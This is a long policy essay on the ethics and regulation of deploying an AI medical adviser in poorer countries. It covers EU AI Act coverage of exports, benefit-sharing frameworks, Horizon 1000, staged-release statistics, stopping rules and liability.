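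Henry Silverman, an American who has taught research ethics in Morocco, told the Fogarty International Center that the main complaint he hears from people in poorer countries is that they can't afford the monthly fee for AI tools. A debate about exploitation can easily overlook this concern about being left out. Vaswani has the opposite worry and wants a human involved, because patients come to be healed "through touch, through dialogue", and many already feel that nobody examines them properly. Her point is strongest where a clinic might replace its staff with the adviser, and weaker in a village without a clinic.

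In Cape Town, several participants wanted regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets companies try a new product under close supervision and learns from the trial. A sandbox would suit a ministry that wants the adviser but doesn't yet know how to judge it.

These are the views of professionals, who seldom rely on a drug shop themselves. The ministry could ask the patients. A random sample of 400 people in the districts would show, to within about five percentage points, what share would rather have the adviser now than wait a year for a version with a nurse line. If the ministry surveyed only a few villages, it would need a larger sample for the same precision. The answers wouldn't settle whether the release is fair, but officials and foreign critics would have less need to guess what patients prefer.

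### Exports and tests outside the European Union

If the host country's approval is weak, the developer's home country might offer some protection. The European Union has the best-known AI law, but van Kolfschooten and colleagues argue that strict European rules may make matters worse for poor countries by encouraging ethics dumping.

The argument starts from a shortage of data. European law forbids the use of people's health data except under certain conditions, such as explicit consent. Hospitals keep records in incompatible formats and may charge heavily for them. The AI Act also requires representative, high-quality data for high-risk systems. Developers therefore have a reason to collect data in poorer countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa, where the rules are often weaker or poorly enforced.

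Van Kolfschooten and colleagues think the same thing happened with drug trials. Placebo trials of Seroquel, AstraZeneca's antipsychotic, took place almost entirely in poorer countries, which they attribute to strict laws in Europe and the United States. From 2005 to 2011, about 28 percent of the trials behind applications for European drug approval took place outside both Europe and North America. But that figure doesn't show why companies ran the trials there, and companies also go abroad because they can recruit patients faster and more cheaply. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues acknowledge that the full extent of health-data collection for AI is hard to trace. They show that developers have an incentive to move it abroad, but not how many have done so because of European law.

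They also make the legal gap sound wider than it is when they write that European data protection law doesn't cover health data from poorer countries if no EU residents are involved. The law covers data that a company handles through its European offices, wherever the people live, so a Berlin developer would have to follow it when using Nigerians' conversations. The gap is real if a company with no European office collects the data, or if someone makes the data anonymous before a European developer gets it. They also write that the EU AI Act doesn't require developers to disclose where their data came from. Article 10 does require the makers of high-risk systems to keep track of where their data came from and why any personal data was originally collected. But a developer can know this without having had anyone's consent.

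For exported systems, the gap is wider. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies the law to companies that supply AI systems in the Union, to organisations based there that use AI systems, and to foreign companies and users if the output is used in the Union. It contains no rule for a system that a European company makes only for people elsewhere. Applied to the adviser, the wording seems to lead to these results:

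| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A Nigerian company's adviser answers patients in France | Yes |
| A Berlin company sells the adviser only to a Nigerian ministry, which runs it | Apparently not |
| A Berlin charity runs the adviser itself for patients in Nigeria | Apparently yes, because the charity is based in the Union |
| A Berlin company tests the adviser in Kano before selling it in France | To the version sold in France, but probably not to the test |

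The difference between the ministry and the charity is odd, since the patients and the software could be the same, but it makes more sense given the law's purpose. The EU AI Act's *Recital 22* explains that the rules reach foreign companies to prevent evasion and to protect people located in the Union, so they weren't written with Nigerian patients in mind.

The EU AI Act exempts most research and testing from its rules before a product goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 requires a plan for these tests, and participants must normally give informed consent. The consent form must include the test's EU-wide identification number, which suggests that legislators had tests inside the EU in mind.

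Europeans are still waiting for much of this protection. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postpones the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also lets developers of AI medical devices use the Act's procedure for real-world tests, which previously covered only the listed uses, so they will find it harder to claim that European law forces them to test in Nigeria.

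The Union could extend its protection further. Since 2004, companies seeking European approval for a drug have had to declare that their trials abroad met European ethical requirements. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues suggest a similar condition for the data behind AI systems sold in Europe. The Union's highest court has already accepted rules that apply to conduct abroad to limit aircraft emissions and protect animals. Critics call such laws imperialism because one side imposes them without negotiation. Defenders reply that Europe is only taking responsibility for harm that Europeans may cause. Their case is fairly strong when a company wants to sell in Europe, since the condition then governs Europe's own market.

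A condition on European sales wouldn't help patients who use an adviser made only for export. To protect them, the Union would have to restrict exports, and the ministry could then fairly complain that foreigners had taken the decision away from it. One possible compromise is to follow the Rotterdam Convention, under which a country that has banned a pesticide must notify an importing country before companies ship it there. A similar rule for AI would leave the decision to the ministry but require the developer to tell it which European requirements the adviser hasn't met and whether a safer version exists.

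## What is owed in return: sharing the benefits

Even if everyone who can consent has consented, the districts that accept the adviser give the developer useful data and evidence, and bear a risk that people in wealthy countries don't. Research ethicists have debated since the 1990s what a community in this position should get in return.

### Reasonable availability

The oldest answer is that people who help to test a product should be able to get it. CIOMS first stressed this requirement, known as reasonable availability, in 1993. *Fair Benefits and Its Critics* (Wendler and Shah, 2017) quotes the 2016 version, which requires sponsors and researchers to "make every effort" to bring any successful product, and the knowledge gained, to the host community as soon as possible.

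The rule addresses the case that worries people most, in which a company tests a drug on the poor and sells it only to the rich. But it gives the community nothing useful when a study doesn't lead to a working drug, even though the participants took risks. Many studies only observe patients, test early doses, recruit too few people or find that the treatment doesn't work, and Wendler and Shah think such studies may well be the majority. It also isn't obvious that the product is the right form of payment, since we don't expect a sneaker factory to pay its workers in sneakers.

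With AI, "available" can also mean very little. In *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a report for the United Nations University and the Asian Development Bank, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out that an openly licensed system can still be out of reach because the data, computers and experts needed to run it are elsewhere. A developer could meet the wording of its promise by publishing the adviser's code and still leave the districts with nothing they can use.

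### Fair benefits

In March 2001 the bioethics department of the NIH's hospital organised a workshop in Malawi, where Lie argued that researchers shouldn't have to guarantee a product's availability. He still defended this view in *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited* (2010). Workshop participants developed the idea into the fair benefits framework, which they published in 2002. They held that exploitation depends on how much a community gets, whatever form the benefit takes. The community might choose a well or a staffed clinic, and would get it even if the drug being tested failed.

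The framework keeps the older rule of responsiveness, that research must address a health need of the people who bear its risks. It adds three conditions. The benefits must be fair, so they should rise with the risks people take and with what others gain from their help. Local people must help decide what the benefits will be. Finally, a neutral body such as WHO should keep a public record of past agreements, so that a community can compare its offer with what others received.

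The philosopher Joseph Millum objects that ethics committees know how to judge research but not the value of a school. Wendler and Shah reply that the research may be harder to judge. To value an early malaria vaccine study, a committee must estimate the chance that the approach works, that it leads to a safe vaccine, and that local people can afford the result, whereas clean water is simpler to value. Their reply is convincing for early research but less so for the adviser, because the ministry can measure the adviser's value to a district within months.

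### The auction objection

London and the philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that negotiation would let sponsors play poor communities against one another. A sponsor could describe its study to several communities and choose the one that asked for the least.

Suppose a pilot of the adviser is worth $1 million to the developer and would cost district A $100,000 in staff time. If A is the only possible host, the two sides have $900,000 to divide, and an equal split leaves A with $450,000 after its costs. Now suppose district B could host the pilot for $150,000. B will accept any payment above that, so A has to ask for slightly less than $150,000 to win the pilot, which leaves it with under $50,000 after its costs. If the two districts had equal costs, they could bid each other down until the winner gained almost nothing. A's gain depends on how much lower its costs are than B's, and has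 little to do with what its patients contribute. London and Zollman doubted that even strict rules to equalise bargaining power would prevent this race to the bottom.

Much of the dispute concerns the word "determine." The original proposal held that the host community must determine whether the benefits are fair, and critics took this to mean that any deal the community accepts is fair by definition. Wendler and Shah answer that a community determines fairness as a jury determines guilt, by judging the evidence, and can be wrong. They note that the framework's supporters had already acknowledged that a desperate community may agree to an exploitative study. The public record of past deals was meant as an outside check on the bargain.

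This answers the charge that the framework defines fairness as whatever the market will bear, but it doesn't stop communities from underbidding each other. Unlike a jury, which has a law to apply, district A has only a list of earlier deals. If communities underbid each other to get those deals, the list will make low payments look normal. Wendler and Shah concede that the framework contains no theory of fairness and no settled procedure. They leave open whether a community may insist on accepting too little, and whether a sponsor may take a rejected offer to another committee. They have a point when they add that nobody has shown reasonable availability to be fair either.

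A common minimum like the one Wenner proposed would help more than the record alone. If no district would host the pilot for less than $400,000, the developer would still gain $600,000, and A and B would have to compete on the quality of their staff and records rather than on price.

### London's human development approach

London thinks the argument over products and packages starts in the wrong place. In *Justice and the Human Development Approach to International Research* (London, 2005), he criticises what he calls the minimalist view, which holds that a study is fair if it leaves nobody worse off, brings the host some benefit and has everyone's agreement. Robert Temple of the FDA defended the Surfaxin trial in this way, arguing that even the babies on placebo would have been better off because the company was going to improve their hospitals' intensive care.

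The minimalist measures every benefit against what people have now, but those people may be entitled to more. London argues that nobody can tell without asking why they have so little and who is responsible. He holds that people have a claim to basic institutions that serve their basic interests. These institutions, such as the health system, schools and courts, largely determine people's chances in life. On his approach, research in a poor country is justified if it looks for ways to fill the gap between urgent health needs and what these institutions can currently do, and if the institutions will be able to use the results.

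London gives the example of antibiotics for pneumonia. When he wrote, a five-day course cost 27 cents, more than a day's income for roughly a billion people. An adviser that recognises pneumonia does little for a child whose parents can't buy the medicine or whose clinic has none.

Wendler and Shah reply that if people in rich countries have a duty to correct injustice, they owe it to all poor people, including those who live nowhere near a study. A company that gives its drug away in two host countries does not help poor people in neighboring countries. It might do more good by donating to charity and running its trials on fair terms.

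That is a good reason not to make one developer responsible for a whole health system, but it doesn't excuse weakening the system. A developer could pass every minimalist test and still leave clinics less capable than before, by hiring the district's best nurses and keeping patients' histories on its own servers. *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools*, from the charity Resolve to Save Lives, describes work that comes closer to London's ideal. The charity worked with Rwanda's health ministry and health workers to redesign an electronic health record around what nurses needed. Such a record can remain useful after an AI supplier leaves.

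### Responsiveness and post-trial provision in the Declaration of Helsinki

Guidelines have used "responsiveness" for two different rules. In *Responsiveness to Host Community Health Needs* (2008), London separates a community's health needs from its health priorities. Prostate cancer is a need in a poor district where some people have it, but malaria may be the priority because it kills far more people, and at younger ages. The strict rule requires research to address a priority, while the lenient rule accepts any real need if the study also helps the community in other ways, such as by training staff.

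The Surfaxin study shows the difference between the strict and lenient readings. The babies needed surfactant, but good surfactants already existed, and the new drug was no more suitable for poor hospitals. The study therefore fails on the strict reading. It might pass on the lenient one, because the company would modernise intensive care units. The Nuffield Council leaned towards the lenient reading, since almost any study builds local research skills.

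Under paragraph 20 of the 2024 Declaration, research with people in situations of particular vulnerability must respond to their health needs and priorities, and they must stand to benefit from the resulting "knowledge, practices, or interventions". A school wouldn't count, because it doesn't result from the research. The Declaration therefore limits the kind of benefit more than fair benefits does, but less than reasonable availability does, since useful knowledge can be enough. Researchers must also show either that they couldn't do the study with a less vulnerable group or that leaving these people out would prolong their disadvantage.

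A developer can easily justify testing malaria advice in Hausa with Hausa speakers in Kano, but the lower cost of recruiting patients there doesn't justify using them to test features for customers in Ohio.

Paragraph 34 requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial starts, for participants to keep receiving anything that proves beneficial and reasonably safe in the trial, if they still need it afterward. They must tell participants about the arrangement when asking for consent, and only an ethics committee can allow an exception.

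The duty in paragraph 34 covers trial participants but not their neighbours, and it depends on a positive result. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Takeaway*, summarised the trial at Penda's clinics as showing no benefit over standard care. That overstates an inconclusive result, but a sponsor could still say that it hadn't identified the tool as beneficial and so owed the patients nothing. The sponsor may also name a government as the future provider, in which case patients will get nothing from the promise if the ministry has no budget for the tool.

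It is also unclear what "still need" means for a phone service. A mother whose child has recovered doesn't need the adviser today, but she will when the next child has a fever. The developer can hardly tell participants from their neighbours over the phone, and serving both costs little more, so it makes sense to keep the service open to the whole district.

### Terms for an AI release

The rival answers lead to different contracts, though they overlap.

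| Term | What the ministry should get in writing | Strongest support |
|---|---|---|
| Continued access | A period of guaranteed service after the pilot, with the money set aside | Reasonable availability, paragraph 34 |
| Price | A ceiling for several years | Reasonable availability |
| Wealthy-market standard | A date for reaching it, and a penalty for missing it | Reasonable availability |
| Local language | Test questions and results in Hausa that the ministry may keep and reuse | Human development, paragraph 20 |
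| Data | Control over who uses the conversations, and a copy that another supplier can read | Fair benefits, human development |
| Staff | Local people able to test, run and replace the system | Human development |

Continued access may cost less than a developer implies. Penda's tool cost $0.04 a patient in model fees. At that rate, 20,000 consultations a day would cost $800 a day, or $292,000 a year. The developer or donor could put that sum in a separate account before the pilot begins. The price ceiling matters because the ministry will have less bargaining power once people rely on the service and the drug shops have lost customers. A fivefold price increase would raise the yearly bill to $1.46 million.

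The date the better version arrives matters most to patients. If the local release makes 8 serious errors per 1,000 consultations and the wealthy-market standard is 5, each month of delay means about 1,800 extra errors at roughly 600,000 consultations a month. Under reasonable availability, the ministry has a claim to the better version. Under fair benefits, it could accept a later date in exchange for something it values more, such as nurses. A capable ministry can use this flexibility well, but a weak one may give up a safeguard for something less valuable, such as laptops.

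Whether the ministry can ever leave the developer depends on data and staff. Paragraph 32 of the Declaration requires an ethics committee to approve and keep monitoring databases of identifiable patient data collected for research, so a single consent form at the start isn't enough. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend that countries be able to evaluate and audit an AI system locally before they adopt it, and that renewed funding depend on regular reports on outcomes. Both proposals are better protection than a promise of training, because a developer can train fifty people to use the adviser without teaching anyone how to find its mistakes.

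### What Horizon 1000 has promised and delivered

Horizon 1000 is one of the most prominent rollouts these terms might apply to. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced the program in January 2026. It aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) names Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries. According to GeekWire, the tools will help health workers with intake, triage, referral and follow-up, and give them medical information in local languages.

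The partners put the value at $50 million, or "up to" that amount in GeekWire's account. This works out to $50,000 a clinic, but it includes technology and technical support as well as money. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) doesn't break down the total, so outsiders can't tell how much is cash, how much is access to OpenAI's own models, or how the company priced that access.

OpenAI promised to support African leadership, to learn "openly" and to judge success by better care. Its announcement doesn't give a price for use after the pilot, guarantee a period of access, set rules on who may use the data or make any commitment about safety standards. The agreements with Rwanda may cover all of these, since launch announcements rarely include contract terms. But unless the partners publish the agreements, other ministries can't use them for comparison, which was the purpose of the public record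 in the fair benefits framework.

As of July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), a story from Kigali's New Times, still described the clinic deployment as a plan and gave no number of clinics reached. Six months is too soon to call that a failure. The same story lists a separate foundation pledge of up to $7.5 million over three years for a Rwandan centre to develop and spread AI tools. If the centre trains people who can test foreign systems, it could strengthen Rwanda's bargaining position more than the larger project would.

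Language will be an early test of whether the benefits are shared. Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026) reports that about 75 percent of Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda. In the same article, Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, warned that tools that don't work in the language would be a serious barrier to care. Local firms were still developing the technology. OpenEvidence has taken a promising approach to local knowledge. Resolve to Save Lives' *News from Rwanda* reports that 45 Rwandan clinicians are helping to adapt the company's medical AI for places with few resources.

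Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, which finances HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes internationally, pointed out in Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI team up to pilot AI solutions* that many African clinics have no internet connection and some have no electricity. A community that could choose its own benefits might reasonably ask for solar panels first.

The Gates Foundation has since gone much further, pledging in September 2026 at least $1 billion over two years for AI in health, education and farming. Jiang (2026), in the newspaper China Science Daily, reports that about 10 percent will go to digital infrastructure, including data for languages that current tools handle badly. That would put about $100 million into resources many developers could use, which fits London's approach well. The foundation also wants countries and communities to decide how others store and share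 their data. But Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*, observes that more of its money is going to wider access than to safeguards.

Bill Gates makes a serious argument for that emphasis in allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), warning that health inequality will deepen if AI reaches Africa only after it has benefited richer countries. RotaShield shows how much harm a delay can do. Still, safeguards compete with early access for money only when they are expensive.

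AI also cannot replace the aid that governments have withdrawn. Horizon 1000 began about a year after the United States closed its aid agency, USAID (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, said that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

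In 2024 the Asian Development Bank joined an alliance that certifies digital public goods, which are open software, data and other tools that anyone may reuse, and promised to submit its own digital products. Certification could give poor countries access that doesn't depend on one company's goodwill. But Stinckwich and colleagues report that the alliance has not yet recognised any AI system under its standard.

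### Whether a community's gain can offset a user's risk

Suppose the developer offers the districts a new clinic if they accept the adviser without full safeguards. The clinic may save many lives, but it would not benefit a child who dies after bad advice.

The Declaration allows some risk to participants for the benefit of others, as all medical research must. Paragraph 17 requires researchers to compare the risks to participants with the benefits to them and to others affected by the condition under study. Under paragraph 7, however, the search for knowledge may never take precedence over a participant's rights and interests. A school or a well doesn't count in the comparison because it is unrelated to the condition. The community may deserve such a benefit as a fair return, but providing it doesn't make a dangerous study acceptable.

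There is a good argument for a more generous view. Before anyone falls ill, nobody knows whose child will get the bad advice, so every parent has reason to want a package that lowers every child's risk of dying. Whether the developer's offer does that depends on how much the missing safeguards would cost. At 20,000 consultations a day, the safeguards would prevent 60 serious errors daily. If one in fifty of those errors is fatal, they would prevent 438 deaths a year. Suppose vaccination could save a life for every $5,000.

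| Cost of full safeguards | Yearly cost | Lives the safeguards save | Lives the same money saves through vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 a consultation | $730,000 | 438 | 146 |
| $5 a consultation | $36.5 million | 438 | 7,300 |

If the safeguards cost ten cents a consultation, no clinic or vaccine programme bought with the same money can make up for leaving them out. If they cost $5, a well-informed parent could prefer the vaccines. But somebody has to spend the $36.5 million on vaccines, and the developer won't, because it gains only $0.50 a consultation. The argument can justify the choice of a ministry or donor that has the money and spends it on vaccines, but not that of a developer that saves $730,000 by leaving out the ten-cent safeguards and builds a $100,000 school.

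The vaccines also have to reach the adviser's users. If the errors happen in remote villages and the vaccines go to the capital, the villagers are harmed for the sake of other people's health. Some users, such as those who give up a good clinic for the adviser, may also be worse off than they are now. A mother may accept that risk for herself to help her neighbours, but not for her child, however generous the developer has been to the village.

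The developer also owes compensation to people the adviser harms, as researchers do under paragraph 15 of the Declaration. At 8 errors per 1,000, the adviser's mistakes would lead to about three deaths a day. Paying each family $1,000 would cost 16 cents a consultation, about a third of what the developer gains. Proving that the advice caused a death would often be difficult, and no family would think $1,000 enough. The amount also affects whether the developer adds the ten-cent safeguards. They cost about $1,700 for each death they prevent, so a developer that looks only at its profits will add them only if each death costs it more than that.

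## Setting conditions for release and grounds for stopping

If the ministry concludes that the districts would be better off with the adviser, it still needs a contract with the developer. A general promise to monitor safety will be of little use once the developer has changed the model or a child has died. The ministry should settle in advance which parts of the wealthy-market standard the developer may relax, how many people may use the adviser before somebody checks the results, and which results would end the release.

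### Requirements that may vary

The ministry can require different levels of accuracy in different places, because an adviser that improves on a drug shop can still endanger people who live near a good clinic. Supervision can vary too, so a nurse on a phone line may fill in where no doctor can be hired. Where delay causes more deaths, the ministry can also start with less evidence, as long as it starts with fewer people.

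The developer should measure accuracy the same way everywhere. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe their organisation's audit of a Latin American government system that ranks children by risk for child-welfare offices. Its reported ranking score was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But the event it predicts, a child's separation from the family, happens to only about 3 children in 1,000, and the system catches 73 percent of these cases. Among 100,000 children, it would flag the 5,000 with the highest risk scores. About 219 of them would be separated from their families, and the system would miss another 81 children who would be. A ministry that asked only for the ranking score wouldn't learn that more than nine in ten warnings are false alarms, or that about a quarter of the cases get no warning.

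The adviser's accuracy could mislead the ministry in the same way. If 2 percent of callers have an emergency, a system that told everyone to rest at home would be right 98 percent of the time. The ministry should instead check what share of emergencies the adviser sends to a clinic, in each language and age group.

### Minimums that may not

Disclosure, incident reporting, redress and a route to human help are better candidates for fixed minimums. Without them, the ministry can't tell whether the lower standard is still justified, and the people who bear the risk can do little about it.

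Honest disclosure takes little effort, and people can't guard against a weakness they don't know about. The main objection is that a warning may frighten them away from something that would help. A dispute over the malaria vaccine RTS,S tested this objection. Doshi (2020), in *WHO’s malaria vaccine study represents a “serious breach of international ethical standards”*, reported a leading bioethicist's criticism that a study due to vaccinate 720,000 children in Malawi, Ghana and Kenya apparently lacked informed consent. WHO denied any breach, according to Muchangi (2020), in *WHO denies breaching ethics in Kenya malaria vaccine pilot*. In WHO's favour, national immunisation programmes were giving the vaccine, and parents don't normally sign research forms for routine vaccines. But the study was partly meant to find out whether the vaccine made girls more likely to die, which any parent would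 want to know. It was practical to tell parents about that doubt, even if asking for full research consent wasn't.

Incident reporting lets the developer correct a fault before it harms more people. The objection is that reporting takes nurses away from patients and may still produce poor data. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* that voluntary reports by clinicians can be late and incomplete. Recording every conversation with the adviser and having graders check a random sample can avoid much of this burden.

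The reports should include dangerous advice even when it causes no injury. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of an AI tool in sixteen Kenyan clinics that found harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of visits. Clinicians followed them fully or partly in 59 percent of those cases, or almost one visit in twenty overall, but follow-up found no injured patients. Reports limited to injuries would have left out all of these cases.

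A route to human help matters most in emergencies. The ministry can't demand a doctor where there is none, but it can require the adviser to give callers the number of the nearest open clinic. Too many referrals could overwhelm the clinics. If the adviser sent a tenth of its 20,000 daily callers to clinics that can see 400 people, the sickest might wait behind people with colds, so the clinics should help decide which symptoms call for a referral. A developer could also exploit the words "where one exists" by claiming that no help exists. The contract should list the clinics and phone lines by name, and somebody should ring them regularly to check that they answer.

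### Redress and liability

Redress is the most expensive of the four minimums, and lawyers disagree about who should pay for it. Xu proposes that the developer's liability should rise as human review of the system falls. A clinician who reviews the advice would normally be liable, but the developer would share the liability if the system had misled the clinician in a way that was hard to detect. If nobody reviews the advice, the developer would be liable even without proof of negligence. Xu would judge the level of review by what happens in practice. In one hypothetical case, a clinic officially supervises a chatbot that rates suicide risk, but its staff accept 99 percent of the "low-risk" ratings, so the chatbot may count as unsupervised. The adviser plainly counts as unsupervised, because no clinician sees its answers before the caller does.

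Developers can object that this liability would drive them away. At the adviser's expected error rate, paying $1 million for each death would cost $160 a consultation. Paying $1,000 would still cost 16 cents, and nobody pays for the larger number of deaths under present care. If compensation were set at $1,000, the ministry could raise its fee by 16 cents a consultation to cover it. The developer would then break even on compensation at the agreed error rate, gain if it made fewer fatal errors and lose if it made more.

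European law offers the districts little help. The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers software, but in 2025 the European Commission listed its separate AI liability proposal for withdrawal. A mother in Kano would in any case struggle to sue a company in Berlin or California. The ministry should therefore require a compensation deposit inside the country and a local office that accepts claims. The developer also holds the record of what the adviser told her, so the contract should let the ministry accept the family's account if the developer can't produce that record.

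### The malaria vaccine's staged release

The malaria vaccine is also a good model for a staged release. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, gave a positive opinion in 2015, but the main trial had raised several worries. *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* reports that among children who joined the trial at 5 to 17 months, 21 vaccinated children developed meningitis, against 1 in a control group half the size. Cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, was also more common after vaccination. Across all ages in the trial, 2.4 percent of vaccinated girls died, compared with 1.3 percent of girls in the control group. The researchers compared many outcomes, so some of these differences could have been due to chance.

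According to *Safety monitoring of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*, WHO responded by recommending pilots before any wider use. *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* describes how the evaluators divided the pilot regions of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi into 158 areas and randomly chose which would get the vaccine early and which later. They planned to spend four years comparing deaths, severe malaria and the specific dangers the trial had suggested. *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* adds that WHO's advisers agreed at an early stage how the results would guide the decision. They put safety and evidence of benefit first, since health services could fix delivery problems later. WHO recommended the vaccine for wider use in October 2021, after the pilots did not confirm the dangers.

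An AI release can copy the random order and the list of feared harms. It also needs a way to decide how many people should take part in each stage.

### The rule of three

Suppose nobody in the first group comes to harm. The true rate of harm could still be above zero, and the size of the group determines how far above. If the chance of harm in one use is *p*, the chance of *n* uses without any harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5 percent chance of producing no harm is the value of *p* for which

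(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is 3 ÷ *n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the rule to doctors because surgeons were calling new keyhole operations safe after short series without a disaster. Some series were so small that the true rate could have been as high as 12 in 100.

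To rule out a rate of serious harm above 1 in 10,000, the ministry needs 30,000 uses without such harm. The trial at Penda's clinics had 4,693 patients in the AI group, and reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool. The upper limit on the rate is therefore 3 ÷ 4,693, or about 6 in 10,000. In a service with 20,000 consultations a day, that would mean up to 13 cases of serious harm daily. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference between the groups as evidence of equal safety.

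The rule assumes that someone notices every harm. If follow-up finds only half of them, the ministry needs 60,000 uses. The rule also assumes that the uses are independent and resemble later ones, so 30,000 calls in the dry season prove little about malaria advice in the rainy season.

The ministry already expects 8 serious errors per 1,000 consultations, so it can't wait for a group with none. The rule is useful for harms that should almost never happen, such as advice to give a child a poisonous dose. For those, the stages might look like this:

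| Stage | Consultations followed up | Check | Rate ruled out if the harm never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic | 300 | A nurse hears each answer and can correct it at once | Above 1 in 100 |
| A few villages | 3,000 | A nurse reads each conversation the same day | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| Half the districts | 30,000 | Staff phone a random sample of callers | Above 1 in 10,000 |

A fault that occurs once in 1,000 consultations has a 74 percent chance of staying hidden in the first stage, but only a 5 percent chance in the second. In the first two stages, the nurse should count any answer that would have caused the harm, even if she corrected it in time.

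With half the districts connected, the adviser would complete 30,000 consultations in three days, but finding out what happened to the callers would take much longer. If each follow-up call takes five minutes, five people would need about three months to call everyone. One poisonous dose among the 30,000 would raise the upper limit on the rate of such doses to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the ministry would need about 47,000 consultations in total to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

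### When to stop

One confirmed case of a harm on the "almost never" list should be enough to pause the part of the service that caused it. For ordinary errors, the ministry needs a numerical threshold. Clinicians who graded a random sample of 1,000 consultations every week would expect to find about 8 serious errors in each sample if the developer's estimate is right, and about 20 if the ministry's worst fear is right.

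If the ministry pauses the adviser whenever a week's sample contains 18 or more errors, it has a 70 percent chance of catching the bad version in the first week and a 91 percent chance within two weeks. It would wrongly pause the good version in about 8 percent of years. A lower threshold would catch the bad version sooner but cause more false alarms. Each day of a needless pause adds 80 serious errors because callers go back to the care they have now.

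The weekly rule is poor at detecting an adviser that makes 12 errors per 1,000 consultations, which is no better than present care. The ministry can detect one by adding up the weekly samples. After 13 weeks, the clinicians would have graded 13,000 consultations and found about 104 errors if the rate is 8 per 1,000, or 156 if it is 12. If the ministry extends the release only when the total is below 130, it has less than a 2 percent chance of being wrong at either rate. This works only if present care causes 12 errors per 1,000 during those weeks, so the ministry still needs the districts without the adviser for comparison.

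Stopping should usually mean suspending only the part of the service that is failing. If the adviser fails with feverish babies, it can send those callers to a nurse or clinic and keep answering questions about rashes. The ministry also needs its own way to suspend the service, since a right to ask the developer to do so is of little use during a dispute.

The ministry could require the developer to repeat the fixed set of Hausa questions after every change to the model, and to return to the 3,000-consultation stage if it replaces the model. It should let the developer make urgent corrections immediately and test them afterwards, because waiting would leave a known danger in place.

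### Expiry dates and the cost of monitoring

A lower standard should also end on a fixed date unless the ministry renews it for a stated reason. Each relaxed safeguard needs its own date, so that the exemption doesn't outlast the shortage that justified it. If the ministry accepts the adviser without a nurse line because training the nurses takes a year, that permission should last a year.

A useful service could shut down because somebody missed a deadline. The contract can prevent this by letting the adviser keep running in its existing districts while barring expansion and charging whoever caused the delay. The charge has to exceed the cost of the missing safeguard. If the five nurses would cost $200 a day, a penalty of $100 a day makes delay profitable, while callers suffer 40 avoidable errors a day.

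Monitoring costs more per consultation for a small service than for a large one. Grading 1,000 consultations a week at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. If a clinician costs $80 a day, that is roughly $830 a week, or 0.6 cents for each of the adviser's 140,000 weekly consultations. A project with 1,000 consultations a week would pay 83 cents for each one, which is more than our adviser's developer earns per consultation. Small projects in the same language could share graders and test questions.

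The developer should normally pay for monitoring, because it profits from the release and can build the cost into its price. But it shouldn't choose the graders or be able to withhold their wages after a month of poor results, so the money should go into an account that the ministry controls. If a donor pays instead, it should commit the money for as long as the service runs, because a grant that ended after the pilot would leave users less protected once the service expanded.

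### EU-M4all, Europe's procedure for medicines used elsewhere

Drug regulators have some experience applying the same rules to places with different risks. Since 2004, EMA has assessed medicines for use outside the European Union under a procedure now called EU-Medicines for all (EU-M4all), formerly Article 58. EMA's *Medicines for use outside the European Union* explains that its scientists apply the same rigour as for European medicines but weigh the benefits and risks for the people who will take them. A vaccine like RotaShield could fail this test for Europe and pass it for a country where rotavirus kills many children, though the company would need good evidence in both cases.

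Experts from WHO and the intended countries take part in the review, and each country's regulator then makes its own decision. In *Understanding EU-M4all* (Harvey, 2025), EMA's head of international affairs gives the example of lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug. Regulators from eight countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Vietnam, contributed to its review, which took 120 days instead of the usual 210. But according to EMA (2025), these outside experts have no vote on the committee that gives the opinion.

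The procedure also allows a conditional opinion before the evidence is complete. The medicine must meet an unmet need, its benefits must outweigh its risks, the company must be likely to supply the missing data, and the benefit of having the medicine now must outweigh the risk of not having those data yet. These conditions would suit an early release of the adviser. Afterwards, the company must report serious reactions and submit any changes for review. If it gives up the opinion, it must explain why, keep monitoring patients who received the medicine and describe the alternatives where appropriate. The ministry could impose similar duties on a developer that leaves. EMA's opinions stay valid unless the agency says otherwise, but the ministry should set a renewal date.

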